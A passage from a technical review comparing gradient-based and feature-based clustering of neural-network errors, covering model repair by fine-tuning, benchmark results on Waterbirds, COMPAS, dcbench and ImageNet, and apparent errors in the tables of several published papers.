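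For the nine tissue types, two malignant and seven benign, the same calculation gives 0.34 / 0.61 = 0.56. The two figures are much closer than the Independence scores of 0.69 and 0.58, so most of the difference in those scores comes from how many groups fall on each side. Only a little comes from gradient clusters being more distinct than tissue types.

The Compatibility rule may contribute to this spillover. It lets the model lose up to a tenth of its correct answers, so a repair could make the model more likely to classify images as malignant in general. That would fix borderline misses in every group of missed cancers, whatever their cause.

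### What the gradient clusters contained

The two malignant tissue types ended up in different clusters. One cluster held missed adenocarcinoma epithelium, the cancerous lining tissue, and two held missed cancer-associated stroma, the supporting tissue around a tumour. One stroma cluster had darker, less textured patches than the other, and repairing one had a different effect from repairing the other. The gradients appear to reflect a division within the stroma that the tissue labels don't contain. Among the false-alarm clusters, only one contained normal colon lining, and it also contained debris.

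On the ultrasound images, one of the six clusters consisted mostly of false detections and the others of missed catheters. One of the missed-catheter clusters held catheters close to the ultrasound probe, where noise makes them hard to see. The clinicians already knew this situation was difficult and important, but it was rare in the data. Two more clusters matched anatomical locations: the left atrial appendage, a small pouch of the heart, and the large veins leading into the heart. Henn and colleagues interpreted only the gradient clusters, so their results don't show whether the feature clusters would also have isolated the catheters near the probe.

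### What repair cost

Henn and colleagues then compared ways of repairing the model, using the gradient clusters as the failure groups. In the table, accuracy on failures is averaged over the groups. When they repaired one group at a time, they scored each repaired model on the group it was meant to repair.

| Fine-tuning data | Tissue: failures | Tissue: correct cases | Tissue: all | Catheters: failures | Catheters: correct cases | Catheters: all |
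|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| One group | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| One group and correct cases | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All groups | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| All groups, with EWC | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| All groups and correct cases | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

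Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the original task. It was supposed to protect the correct answers without retraining on them, but it didn't do this well on either data set.

Repairing one group at a time worked better on the target than repairing all groups together. With correct cases included, single-group repair fixed 92% of the target's unseen tissue errors, against 62% for joint repair. Henn and colleagues suggest that the groups conflict during fine-tuning, so an engineer should start with the failures that matter most. Among the catheter groups, the difference was largest for the one near the probe, where single-group repair reached 0.96 and joint repair only 0.39. But this group was rare, so it contributed few examples to the joint training set. Giving it more weight might have helped as much as repairing it separately.

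Every repair made the tissue model less accurate overall. The model originally got 91% of the patches right, so a one-point drop in accuracy on those patches cancels a gain of about ten points on the 9% it got wrong. Losing 9% of the correct patches lowers overall accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Raising accuracy to 0.92 on the repaired group and to an average of 0.23 on the others fixes about a third of the errors, which adds only about 3 points. Overall accuracy therefore falls from 0.91 to 0.86.

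The catheter model had far more errors to fix, and joint repair with correct cases raised its accuracy from 0.59 to 0.78. Single-group repair reached only 0.64, partly because accuracy on the correct cases fell to 0.73. That is well below the 0.9 floor, which may not have been applied, since the description of these runs doesn't mention it.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar drawback when they retrained a malware detector on 50 to 200 apps chosen by various selection methods. The apps came from a test set, half of which dated from 2018, a year later than the original training data. Average accuracy on the rest of that set fell by 1 to 5 points. So even when a high Learnability score shows that the errors in a group belong together, fine-tuning on them may not be a good idea.

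### Does the test favour gradients?

Fine-tuning follows loss gradients, so a test based on fine-tuning may favour groups made from loss gradients. A small gradient step on one error lowers the loss on another if the dot product of their gradients is positive. A step on part of a tight gradient cluster should therefore lower the loss on the rest of the cluster and hardly affect clusters whose gradients are at right angles to it. For a single small step, gradient clustering comes close to grouping errors by what Learnability and Independence measure.

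Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, derive a version of this dot product that corrects for curvature. Two of the authors also worked on the earlier paper with Henn. They update the model once on a set of failures, and the log-probability of another example z then changes by

γ · (gradient for the failures)ᵀ G⁻¹ (gradient for z),

where both gradients are of log-probabilities, γ is the step size and G is the Fisher information matrix, which takes the place of the Hessian in an influence function. They use the formula to find training examples that conflict with the repair. The same formula explains why a group of errors with similar gradients should be easy to repair together.

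Henn and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that gradient clusters might score higher because they are "more aligned with the repairment method". The result is still informative, because gradients change over the many steps of a real repair and the pipeline distorts the original distances before k-means is applied. If the outcome had been guaranteed, gradients would also have beaten features on catheter Learnability, where the two only tied.

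The learning rates for the two data sets also fit the objection. Henn and colleagues fine-tuned the tissue model at 10⁻⁶ and the catheter model at 10⁻⁴. Smaller steps keep a model closer to the region where its original gradients are accurate, and gradients had a larger advantage on the tissue slides. But the tasks and networks also differed, and the number of steps isn't reported, so this may be a coincidence.

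One defense of the test is that repair is often the purpose. An engineer who plans to fine-tune on collected errors wants to know which errors a given run will fix, so the alignment between gradients and repair is an advantage. Henn and colleagues explicitly take this view.

The reply is convincing only if the repair is fine-tuning on those errors. It fails for the 139 technology stories in the news example, which probably needed new labels instead. More profile photographs might fix both kinds of gender error on faces in profile, but the repair test would probably count them as two independent failure types, because fine-tuning on one doesn't help the other. A hospital that only wants to warn its doctors when not to trust the model doesn't need a repair. And someone who fixes a chatbot by rewriting its instructions changes none of its parameters, so the loss gradient doesn't describe that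 fix.

Repairing the model by deleting harmful training data instead wouldn't make the test neutral. Tanno and colleagues use deletion to repair a given failure group, but they don't compare ways of forming the group. They choose the examples to delete with products of gradients like the one above, so a test based on deletion might favour influence embeddings, which use nearly the same product. A fairer test would collect new data for each group, train a new model from scratch and check which of the old errors disappeared. Training from scratch also follows gradients, but not the ones that the analyst clustered.

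### Feature clusters under the same kind of test

Feature clusters have no such built-in advantage, yet they also predict fairly well what retraining will fix. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues tested this on two networks that classify small photographs into ten classes. For each of a network's ten largest error clusters, they added 85% of the cluster to the original training set, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%. They repeated this five times with different random splits. On average, retraining fixed 67% of the held-out members for one network and 69% for the other, compared with 28% and 30% of the errors in other clusters.

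Two later teams adapted the test. In *GIST*, Tambon and colleagues (2023) took features from the failing model instead of an outside network, and clustered test inputs that a program had generated to provoke errors. For each generation method, they used the five largest clusters from each of two models. Zhang and colleagues used three randomly chosen clusters for each of four tasks. The percentages below are averages over the clusters tested.

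| Study | Errors | Fixed in the retrained cluster | Fixed in other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Photographs, 12-layer network | 67% | 28% |
| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Photographs, ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |
| Tambon and colleagues | Photographs with small alterations | 76% | 10% |
| Tambon and colleagues | Photographs from an image generator | 54% | 8% |
| Tambon and colleagues | Film reviews with altered words | 93% | 36% |
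| Zhang and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 67% | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Steering angles from road images | 87% | 19% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Android malware | 81% | 32% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Film reviews | 79% | 16% |

None of these tests included random groups, but comparing each cluster with the others largely makes up for that. If the clusters were random, retraining on one would fix the same share of errors in all of them. The large gaps in every row are therefore good evidence that the clusters contain information about which errors are related.

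This information may not come from the features. Aghababaeyan and colleagues added the true class and the predicted class to each feature vector as two extra numbers, so their clusters might partly reproduce simple confusions, such as cats mistaken for dogs. Sorting the errors by true and predicted class might have worked as well. Two other problems could make the scores too high. Aghababaeyan and colleagues included errors on the training images in their clusters, and unless they removed these before the test, some of the "unseen" members were already in the training set. In the tests by Tambon and colleagues, the program made inputs for many models from the same starting examples, so a cluster could contain several altered copies of one photograph, some used for retraining and some for testing.

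Tambon and colleagues suspect that spillover was high on their film reviews because the task has only two classes. With two classes, any change that flips a wrong answer makes it right, even if the retraining data had nothing to do with that error. The same concern applies to Henn's comparison, because the tissue slides also have two classes. But repairing false alarms on the slides fixed no missed cancers, and random flipping would have fixed some. Zhang and colleagues also used film reviews with two classes, but their spillover was only 16%.

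Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that each cluster represents a unique fault is too strong, because they tested only three clusters per task and retraining on one cluster fixed between 12% and 42% of the errors in the others. Their scores also can't be compared with those for Henn's gradient clusters, because the tasks, the amount of retraining and the number of groups differ. The largest models in these tests were text classifiers such as RoBERTa, which are far smaller than current language models. Retraining a larger model on one group might fix more or fewer of the errors in the others, and these results don't show which.

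### Choosing data for repair

Failure groups can also be used to choose which new examples to label. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) introduces SAFE, a method that clusters the features of a model's errors and then picks unlabelled images close to those clusters. An engineer labels these images and retrains the model on them and the original data. The evaluation used six networks, most of them for monitoring drivers.

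SAFE gave the best accuracy on all six networks. One that locates points on a face improved from 45.0% to 79.2%. It reached 73.8% with the same number of randomly selected training images, so most of the improvement came from more data. SAFE's lead over random selection ranged from 0.5 to 5.3 percentage points across the six. SAFE also beat HUDD, an older method that clusters heatmaps computed inside the failing network. But the two methods choose images differently after clustering, so the result doesn't show that features are better than heatmaps.

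*DeepRepair* (2020) repairs image classifiers by giving training images the visual style of collected failures. On all three networks tested, clustering the failures first worked better than picking them at random for most of the failure patterns. A model repaired for one pattern usually improved on the others too, and more so with clustering than without. This spillover is desirable in a repair, but it counts against the groups under Independence, because low spillover helps to show that two groups are distinct.

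### Replications

No independent team appears to have repeated Henn and colleagues' comparison of gradients with features. Their shorter workshop paper, *Gradient Clustering for Subtyping of Prediction Failures*, restates the result for gradient clusters but does not cover how to repair the model.

Software testers have continued to cluster features. *CAFD* (2026), a method for choosing test inputs that reveal errors, counts faults using the clusters of Aghababaeyan and colleagues. It treats a fault as detected once a test set contains one error from its cluster. At the spillover rates in the table, this way of counting would often list related errors as separate faults.

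## Tests in which the right groups are known beforehand

A repair test can favour gradients, because fine-tuning itself follows gradients. Researchers avoid this problem when they know the right groups beforehand. Some use data in which people have labelled the subgroups. Others plant an error in the training data and check whether a method finds the examples it affects. The right groups in these tests usually depend on something in the input, such as the background of a photograph, so any bias would more likely favour features.

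Gradient methods still scored higher in most of these tests. But there is often a simpler explanation for their lead than that they grouped errors better, and some of the published numbers are unreliable.

### GRASP and the same procedure on features

Zeng and colleagues' method, GRASP (Gradient Space Partitioning), clusters the loss gradients of all training examples, one class at a time, using DBSCAN with centred cosine distance. As a control, they ran FeaSP, which applies the same procedure to features.

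The tests used four data sets. Waterbirds has 11,788 pictures of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the model must tell the two kinds of bird apart. Most birds appear on their usual background, so the minority group in each class is the birds on the other background. COMPAS has 7,214 records of criminal defendants, and the model predicts who will reoffend. Each class is divided into six groups by race and sex. CivilComments has toxic and non-toxic online comments, grouped by whether they mention an identity such as "Black" or "Muslim". The fourth data set is synthetic and has 1,000 points in ten clumps on a plane, with four majority clumps and one minority clump in each class.

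The models were logistic regressions for the synthetic points and for Waterbirds, a small three-layer network for COMPAS and BERT for CivilComments. This table gives the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures agreement with the true groups:

| Data | Clustering | Features | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | K-means | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Synthetic, 5% of labels flipped | K-means | 0.36 | 0.64 |
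| Waterbirds | K-means | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Waterbirds | DBSCAN, Euclidean | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Waterbirds | DBSCAN, cosine | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS | DBSCAN, cosine | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| CivilComments | DBSCAN, cosine | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Gradients scored higher in every row. Their lead was smallest on CivilComments, which is the closest case to current language models because it is the only one that uses text and the only one that uses a transformer.

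For Waterbirds, the k-means rows give the fairest comparison, because DBSCAN's results depend on its radius. Zeng and colleagues tried radii from 0.1 to 0.7 for both representations. If they also used that range with Euclidean distance, it was probably far too small for ResNet-50 features, which typically lie much further apart. DBSCAN would then find no neighbours and mark every image as an outlier, which gives an ARI of exactly zero.

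### What the Waterbirds score measures

The ARI counts pairs of examples that two groupings both put together. Let n_kl be the number of examples from true group k in cluster l, a_k the size of group k, b_l the size of cluster l, n the total number of examples, and P(m) = m(m − 1)/2 the number of pairs among m examples. Then

ARI = (Σ_kl P(n_kl) − E) / (½[Σ_k P(a_k) + Σ_l P(b_l)] − E),

with E = Σ_k P(a_k) · Σ_l P(b_l) / P(n), the number of shared pairs expected by chance.

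Large groups contribute most of the pairs. The standard Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the two majority groups make up 95% of the images. If the index covers all four groups at once, a method can get most of its score by separating landbirds from waterbirds. GRASP and FeaSP do this automatically because they cluster each class separately.

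These are the scores that some simple groupings would get on that training set:

| Grouping | ARI over all four groups |
|---|---|
| One cluster per class, so no minority found | 0.87 |
| Each class split in half at random | 0.39 |
| A random 8% of each class in a second cluster | 0.72 |
| All minority images and 10% of the majority in a second cluster | 0.78 |

Clustering features with k-means scored 0.39, the same as splitting the data in half at random. Clustering gradients with k-means scored 0.72, the same as picking out a random 8% of the data. Even GRASP, at 0.75, scored lower than a method that finds no minority would.

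Zeng and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the classes, but their scores are hard to explain unless they did. Within the landbirds alone, an even split would score at most about 0.01, even with every minority image on the same side. On the synthetic data, k-means on the coordinates they describe would score at most about 0.35 within a class, but they report 0.55.

The higher score for gradients still comes from the scaling by error, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the clusters match the backgrounds. K-means tends to split a broad cloud of features into parts of similar size. In gradient space, most correctly classified images are near zero, so k-means produces one large cluster and one small one, which raises the pooled ARI whatever the small cluster contains. The small cluster may well hold most of the minority images, as in the last row of the table, but the index can't distinguish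 that from chance. The share of minority images in each cluster would have shown whether the clusters match the backgrounds.

The claim that GRASP tolerates bad data on Waterbirds is also doubtful. Zeng and colleagues flipped the labels of 2% of the images and blurred or otherwise altered another 3%. Five of the six Waterbirds scores, including those for features, stayed the same to four decimals. Actually rerunning the tests on the altered data would almost certainly have changed those scores slightly.

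### Minority groups or wrong answers

Even a perfect score on Waterbirds would not show whether gradients can be used to distinguish one kind of error from another, because the minority groups are also the ones the model gets wrong most often. An ordinary model in these experiments had 97% accuracy on the test images, with groups weighted as in the training data, but only 61% on its worst group. *GradTune*, a method for retraining a network's last layer, starts from the observation that ordinary models also have larger gradients on minority-group examples in held-out data.

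Separating long gradients from short ones would therefore partly separate the minority from the majority, and FeaSP can't do this. So GRASP's lead over FeaSP includes any gain an analyst could get by separating the examples the model got right from those it got wrong before clustering. The results don't show how much of the lead would remain if both methods clustered only the errors.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the loss alone can't separate a minority example from a mislabelled one, because both have a high loss, whereas the gradient also depends on where the example lies in feature space. This is right in principle, but they didn't report the ARI of a simple split by loss, so we don't know how much using the gradient improves on that.

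Just Train Twice (JTT) makes roughly that split. It trains a model, treats the examples with high loss as the minority, and trains again with more weight on them. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists JTT's worst-group accuracy as 86.7% on Waterbirds and 69.3% on CivilComments. GRASP reached 69% and 68%. The comparison is rough because JTT's settings were chosen using group labels on the validation data, and the models also differ. But when Zeng and colleagues also used such labels, GRASP rose only to 73% on Waterbirds. Clustering gradients evidently isn't necessary for good results on Waterbirds.

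The COMPAS result is harder to explain as a split between right and wrong predictions. Each class has six groups, which such a split can't reproduce, and gradients scored 0.55 while features scored 0.30. This is probably the paper's best evidence that gradients carry useful information about subgroups. However, race and sex are attributes of the people in the data, and errors in several of the twelve groups may have the same cause, so an analyst looking for causes might not want clusters that match those groups.

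### Retraining on the recovered groups

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the groups were useful for training. They removed the examples that DBSCAN had marked as outliers and trained a new model with group distributionally robust optimisation (gDRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

min_θ max_k (1/|G_k|) Σ_{i∈G_k} L(x_i, y_i; θ).

G_k is the set of examples in group k. The table shows accuracy on the worst of the true groups in the test data. GEORGE clusters features and uses some information about the error. EIIL looks for the split that most violates the assumption that one classifier suits every group.

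| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | COMPAS | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| EIIL | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| GEORGE | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| FeaSP | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GRASP | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| True groups | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

On Waterbirds, the feature-based GEORGE beat GRASP by 0.75 to 0.69, although its ARI was only 0.28. EIIL matched GRASP with an ARI of 0.01. A high ARI was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good retraining, which is less surprising if the index mostly reflects how well the classes are kept apart. All these methods fell well short of those that use group labels. *SAGE* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, lists 92.9% and 89.9% on Waterbirds for two such methods.

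FeaSP did much worse on Waterbirds than ordinary training. If DBSCAN marked most images as outliers, the new model had little data to learn from, and its low accuracy is due more to the choice of radius than to the features.

On COMPAS, all the methods scored about the same except EIIL, which failed. GRASP scored 0.474 and ordinary training 0.471. On the synthetic data, GRASP scored 0.80 and ordinary training 0.67. All the synthetic scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so the worst group probably contained 15 test points, of which GRASP got only two more right than ordinary training did.

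On the remaining dataset, CivilComments, GRASP scored 0.68 and FeaSP 0.61. But FeaSP's worst-group and average accuracy there both match EIIL's to four decimals, and its COMPAS results match GEORGE's in the same way. A copying error is more likely than two different methods producing exactly the same model by accident.

Zeng and colleagues also report identical results for Waterbirds with corrupted images and for CivilComments. In both columns, GEORGE has a worst-group accuracy of 0.5897 and an average of 0.9100, and GRASP has 0.6798 and 0.9004. GEORGE's 0.5897 can't be a Waterbirds result, because each group in the standard test set has either 642 or 2,255 images, and no whole number of correct answers out of either gives 0.5897. So the paper has no usable worst-group result for GEORGE on corrupted Waterbirds, and probably none for GRASP.

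No corrected tables seem to be public. The preprint record of Zeng and colleagues lists only one version, from October 2022. They presented the work again, with one more author, at a 2023 workshop. The workshop abstract claims better worst-group performance but no longer claims better group identification.

### Errors planted in 1,235 models

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed, which clusters influence embeddings, on dcbench, a collection of 1,235 trained models with planted errors. The makers of dcbench planted each error by removing most examples of one kind from the training data, introducing a misleading correlation, or mislabeling some examples. The inputs are photographs, chest x-rays and recordings of brain activity (EEG).

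Each model comes with a list of the examples in the damaged slice. Precision at 10 is the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that are on this list. Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino, at that time the best method on the benchmark:

| Input | Rare: InfEmbed | Rare: Domino | Correlation: InfEmbed | Correlation: Domino | Wrong labels: InfEmbed | Wrong labels: Domino |
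|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Chest x-rays | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| EEG | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

InfEmbed won in eight of the nine cases and lost on mislabelled EEG recordings. Its largest lead was on rare photographs. The results have no margins of error, so a lead as small as the 0.02 for correlations in chest x-rays may be due to chance.

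"Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings" also reports that InfEmbed had higher precision than Domino in 1,219 of 1,235 models, and that its slices were more coherent in all of those. But the coherence score is the k-means objective, computed on influence embeddings. InfEmbed chooses its clusters to optimize that same objective, so its better score is not independent evidence that its slices are more coherent.

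The two methods differ in almost every way, which is the main problem with comparing them. Domino fits a mixture model to embeddings from a separate model (CLIP for photographs), together with labels and the failing model's predictions, whereas InfEmbed runs k-means on vectors made from the failing model's gradients. InfEmbed's lead could come from the gradients, from using any internal information from the failing model, or from the clustering method.

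### Newer results on the same benchmark

Results from 2025 give some idea of how much the algorithm matters. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, introduced a method called MCSD and ran it on the 886 dcbench models that are publicly available, all of them for photographs. Like Domino, MCSD uses CLIP features. It links each example to its nearest neighbours and gives every example a weight w_i between 0 and 1, chosen to maximise

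Σ_i w_i L_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij, with Σ_i w_i ≤ αn.

The number q_ij is 1 if example j is one of the nearest neighbours of example i, and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours examples with a high loss, and the second favours examples that are neighbours of one another. The user sets λ, which balances the two, and α, the largest share of the data that the slice may contain.

These are the precision-at-10 scores for photographs from both papers:

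| Method | Correlation | Rare | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, 2023 tests | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| InfEmbed, 2023 tests | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Domino, 2025 tests | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Spotlight, 2025 tests | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| PlaneSpot, 2025 tests | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| MCSD, 2025 tests | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

MCSD beat Domino by 0.09 to 0.11 using the same kind of features. InfEmbed beat Domino by about as much on correlations (0.10) and wrong labels (0.07). So on two of the three planted errors, a better search through features helped about as much as switching to both gradients and a different clustering method. InfEmbed's lead was clearly larger only on the third, rare photographs (0.25).

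But even that lead is uncertain, because Domino scored 0.40 on rare slices in the 2023 tests and 0.53 in the 2025 tests. The two papers may have used different sets of models or different settings. Against the later Domino score, InfEmbed's lead would be half as large. Yu and colleagues cite InfEmbed but did not test it, so there is no direct comparison with MCSD.

A controlled test would take fairly little work because, according to Wang and colleagues, dcbench supplies each model with its activations and predictions, the CLIP embeddings and the list of planted examples. Someone could compute the last layer's features and gradients for the same misclassified examples and run k-means on both. A third version, with the features sorted by true and predicted class, would show whether the gradient adds anything to the error information already available.

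### What precision at 10 misses

Precision at 10 also says little about the rest of a slice. A slice of 500 examples can score 1.0 if its ten most typical members belong to the planted group, even if most of the other 490 don't. Konforti and colleagues therefore report a second number, the share of all the slice's members that belong to the planted group. They tested existing methods on ordinary networks, among others:

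| Data | Domino: precision at 10 | Domino: whole slice | GEORGE: precision at 10 | GEORGE: whole slice | K-means: precision at 10 | K-means: whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MetaShift | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

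On Waterbirds, about half of the ten images that Domino ranked highest came from the right group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. The top ten would therefore give a very misleading impression of the rest. Wang and colleagues report only precision at 10 for dcbench, so InfEmbed's slices could have the same weakness.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes a related failure, in which Domino's top slice for one vision model contained 64% of all the false negatives. Such a slice contains many errors but doesn't separate their causes, and the paper concludes that it is unlikely to help anyone fix the model.

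Plain k-means performed very poorly in the table. Konforti and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses only the similarity of embeddings and no information about errors. Their method, CB-SLICE, had a precision at 10 of 0.78 to 1.0, and they attribute its success partly to clustering only misclassified examples. CB-SLICE also requires a network that first predicts concepts named by people, so comparing it with k-means doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out correctly classified examples. Still, the comparison is another reason to suspect that GRASP's lead over FeaSP comes largely from separating wrong answers from right ones.

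The same experiments show that a labelled group isn't necessarily a failure mode. About 80% of the landbirds on water were classified correctly, so the background alone didn't cause the errors. One of CB-SLICE's groups contained landbirds that the network had misclassified as medium-sized. In the data, about 94% of the birds labelled as medium-sized are waterbirds. A method that separated these landbirds from the others on water would diagnose the model more precisely, but it would get a lower ARI based on backgrounds because it split a labelled group.

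### Blind spots in synthetic images

SpotCheck, from Plumb and colleagues, uses simple computer-drawn images in which the model has to detect a square. Researchers control attributes such as the background and the colour of the objects, and they train each model to fail on chosen combinations of these attributes, called blind spots. The discovery rate is the share of these blind spots that a method finds. The false discovery rate is the share of the groups the method reports that don't match any blind spot.

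Wang and colleagues ran a reduced version of the benchmark with four variable attributes:

| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| InfEmbed | 0.91 | 0.15 |

InfEmbed found the most blind spots, but it also reported about twice as many false groups as PlaneSpot. The extra discoveries are worth the extra false groups if an engineer can dismiss a false group at a glance, but PlaneSpot may be the better choice if every reported group leads to a round of data collection.

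The difference in discovery is also small compared with the uncertainty. InfEmbed leads PlaneSpot by only 0.06, and Wang and colleagues print 0.09 in brackets after InfEmbed's 0.91, presumably a standard deviation or standard error. The bracketed value for the false discovery rate, 0.62, must be a mistake, because a rate between 0 and 1 that averages 0.15 can't have a standard deviation above 0.36.

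PlaneSpot is a better control than Domino because it uses the failing model's own last layer. On a two-class task like this one, it also has the whole residual, so it loses part of the last-layer gradient only by compressing the features to two dimensions. Its score of 0.85 suggests that features combined with error information can perform nearly as well as influence embeddings when both describe the same model. But PlaneSpot came last in Yu and colleagues' tests on dcbench, so good results on drawn squares don't carry over reliably to photographs.

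The choice of clustering algorithm is a less serious confound here, because it made little difference once Wang and colleagues had the influence embeddings. InfEmbed's discovery rate was 0.92 when they replaced k-means with DBSCAN and 0.89 when they replaced it with spectral clustering. They didn't try the same algorithms on features, which would have shown whether the embeddings were responsible for InfEmbed's lead.

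### A mark on bone-age x-rays

The bone-age test by Wang and colleagues also checks whether clustering finds a planted error. The model, a ResNet-50, sorts x-rays into five age groups, and they marked every training image in the mid-puberty group. They repeated the test using a tag, a stripe and a blur as the mark. The dataset has 12,282 training images and 200 test images.

For each signal, InfEmbed-Rule searched for slices with at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy, and it returned two every time. The images in the less accurate slice were labelled mid-puberty, as expected. About 80% of that slice's 50 strongest opponents carried the signal, compared with about 20% expected in a random list of training images if the five age groups were equally common.

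This is a good result for tracing errors back to the training data, but a weak test of clustering. The planted error affects one entire class, so a table of accuracy by age group would have revealed it without clustering. Any method that sorts errors by their true class would pass this test, including all the feature-based methods that work on one class at a time. Wang and colleagues didn't run any of these for comparison. Because the planted error coincides with a class, the evidence from the opponents is weaker too.

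MNIST-Sum, one of the data sets used by Konforti and colleagues, is a harder test because it plants errors in only part of a class. The network has to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. Konforti and colleagues coloured 90% of the (1, 1) pairs red, so the network tends to fail on the rest. These share the class "2" with (0, 2) and (2, 0), so sorting by class isn't enough to isolate them. Konforti and colleagues also removed most of the (2, 2) pairs, which share the class "4" with (1, 3) and (3, 1). Domino and GEORGE found these groups only partly, with a precision at 10 of 0.44 and 0.33. Konforti and colleagues didn't test a gradient method on MNIST-Sum, and Yu and colleagues didn't test one on dcbench.

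## What people find in groups of naturally occurring errors

Researchers who plant an error know which examples belong together, but with natural errors someone has to look through each group and work out what its members share. They may find nothing, or settle on a plausible but false explanation. Johnson and colleagues point out that in many papers on slice discovery, the researchers describe their own groups, and that most never check whether the model does worse on the full set of examples that fit the description.

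### Photographs

Wang and colleagues describe eight of the 25 slices that InfEmbed-Rule returned on ImageNet:

| True label | Usual wrong prediction | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sidewinder | Horned viper | The snakes look alike |
| Breastplate | Cuirass | A cuirass is a breastplate joined to a backplate |
| Borzoi or collie | Border collie | The dogs look alike |
| Gown | Groom | Some photographs labelled "groom" also show a gown |
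| Windsor tie | Suit | Ties and suits appear together |
| Lipstick, bib and others | Sunglasses | The photographs also show sunglasses |
| Maillot | Maillot | Two classes refer to the same garment |
| Vine snake or analog clock | Various | Clock hands may look like thin snakes |

Several of these groups suggest a problem with the labels rather than the model. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so a model can be marked wrong for answering "sunglasses" when the picture shows both sunglasses and lipstick. An engineer who saw these groups would probably change the labels or the scoring before retraining the model.

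Most of the eight slices would also show up in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the model predicts each class for each true class. Sidewinders classified as horned vipers fall in one cell, and the two dog breeds fall in two cells of the same column. The slice with vine snakes and clocks is the exception. Its wrong predictions are spread over many classes, so someone reading a confusion matrix would not have grouped them.

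The slice containing both snakes and clocks is the most interesting result and also the least certain. Wang and colleagues base their explanation on the slice's four strongest opponents, the photographs that most increase its total loss, which all show a clock hand. But if the clocks have larger gradients than the snakes, photographs that increase the loss only on the clocks can rank as the strongest opponents. The snakes and clocks could also be two unrelated problems that one more split would have separated, because InfEmbed-Rule stops splitting as soon as a set meets its criteria.

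Both doubts are easy to test. Influence adds up over examples, so an analyst could compute each opponent's influence on the snakes and on the clocks separately. An even more direct test would be to paint out the clock hands and run the model again. Wang and colleagues report neither check. The opponents also came from the test set, so at best they resemble the training photographs that caused the errors.

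Wang and colleagues didn't present feature-based groups of the same errors. Features might well have produced the sidewinder group too, since sidewinders and horned vipers look alike, although they might also have mixed in horned vipers that the model misclassified as sidewinders. Without that comparison, the case study shows that gradient-based groups can make sense to a person, but not that they make more sense than other groups.

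### News stories and the confusion matrix

On the news stories, nine slices contained 438 of BERT's 475 errors. Wang and colleagues also list how often the model made each confusion:

| True class | Predicted class | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Business | 30% |
| Business | Science and technology | 25% |
| Business | World | 10.3% |
| World | Business | 9.4% |
| Science and technology | World | 8.5% |
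| World | Science and technology | 7.3% |
| Business | Sports | 4.1% |
| Science and technology | Sports | 2.7% |

The slices closely match this table. The slice of 45 business stories classified as "world" contains over 90% of the 49 errors of that kind (10.3% of 475). The slice of 139 technology stories, whose labels are probably wrong, contains at least about 90% of the technology stories that the model classified as "business".

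A third slice has 20 stories, including one about emergency money for a Texas welfare agency, one about a man who lies awake thinking about bank signs, and one about a casino planned next to Leeds United's stadium. The paper's table of examples almost certainly has the wrong heading for this slice. It describes the slice, like the first one, as business stories classified as "world", but that would require 18 errors of that kind, and the first slice leaves at most four. The paper's text describes a small slice of business stories classified as "sports", and 4.1% of the errors is 19 or 20, enough to supply the 18. The heading matters because, if it were right, InfEmbed would have divided one confusion into two groups, which a confusion matrix can't do.

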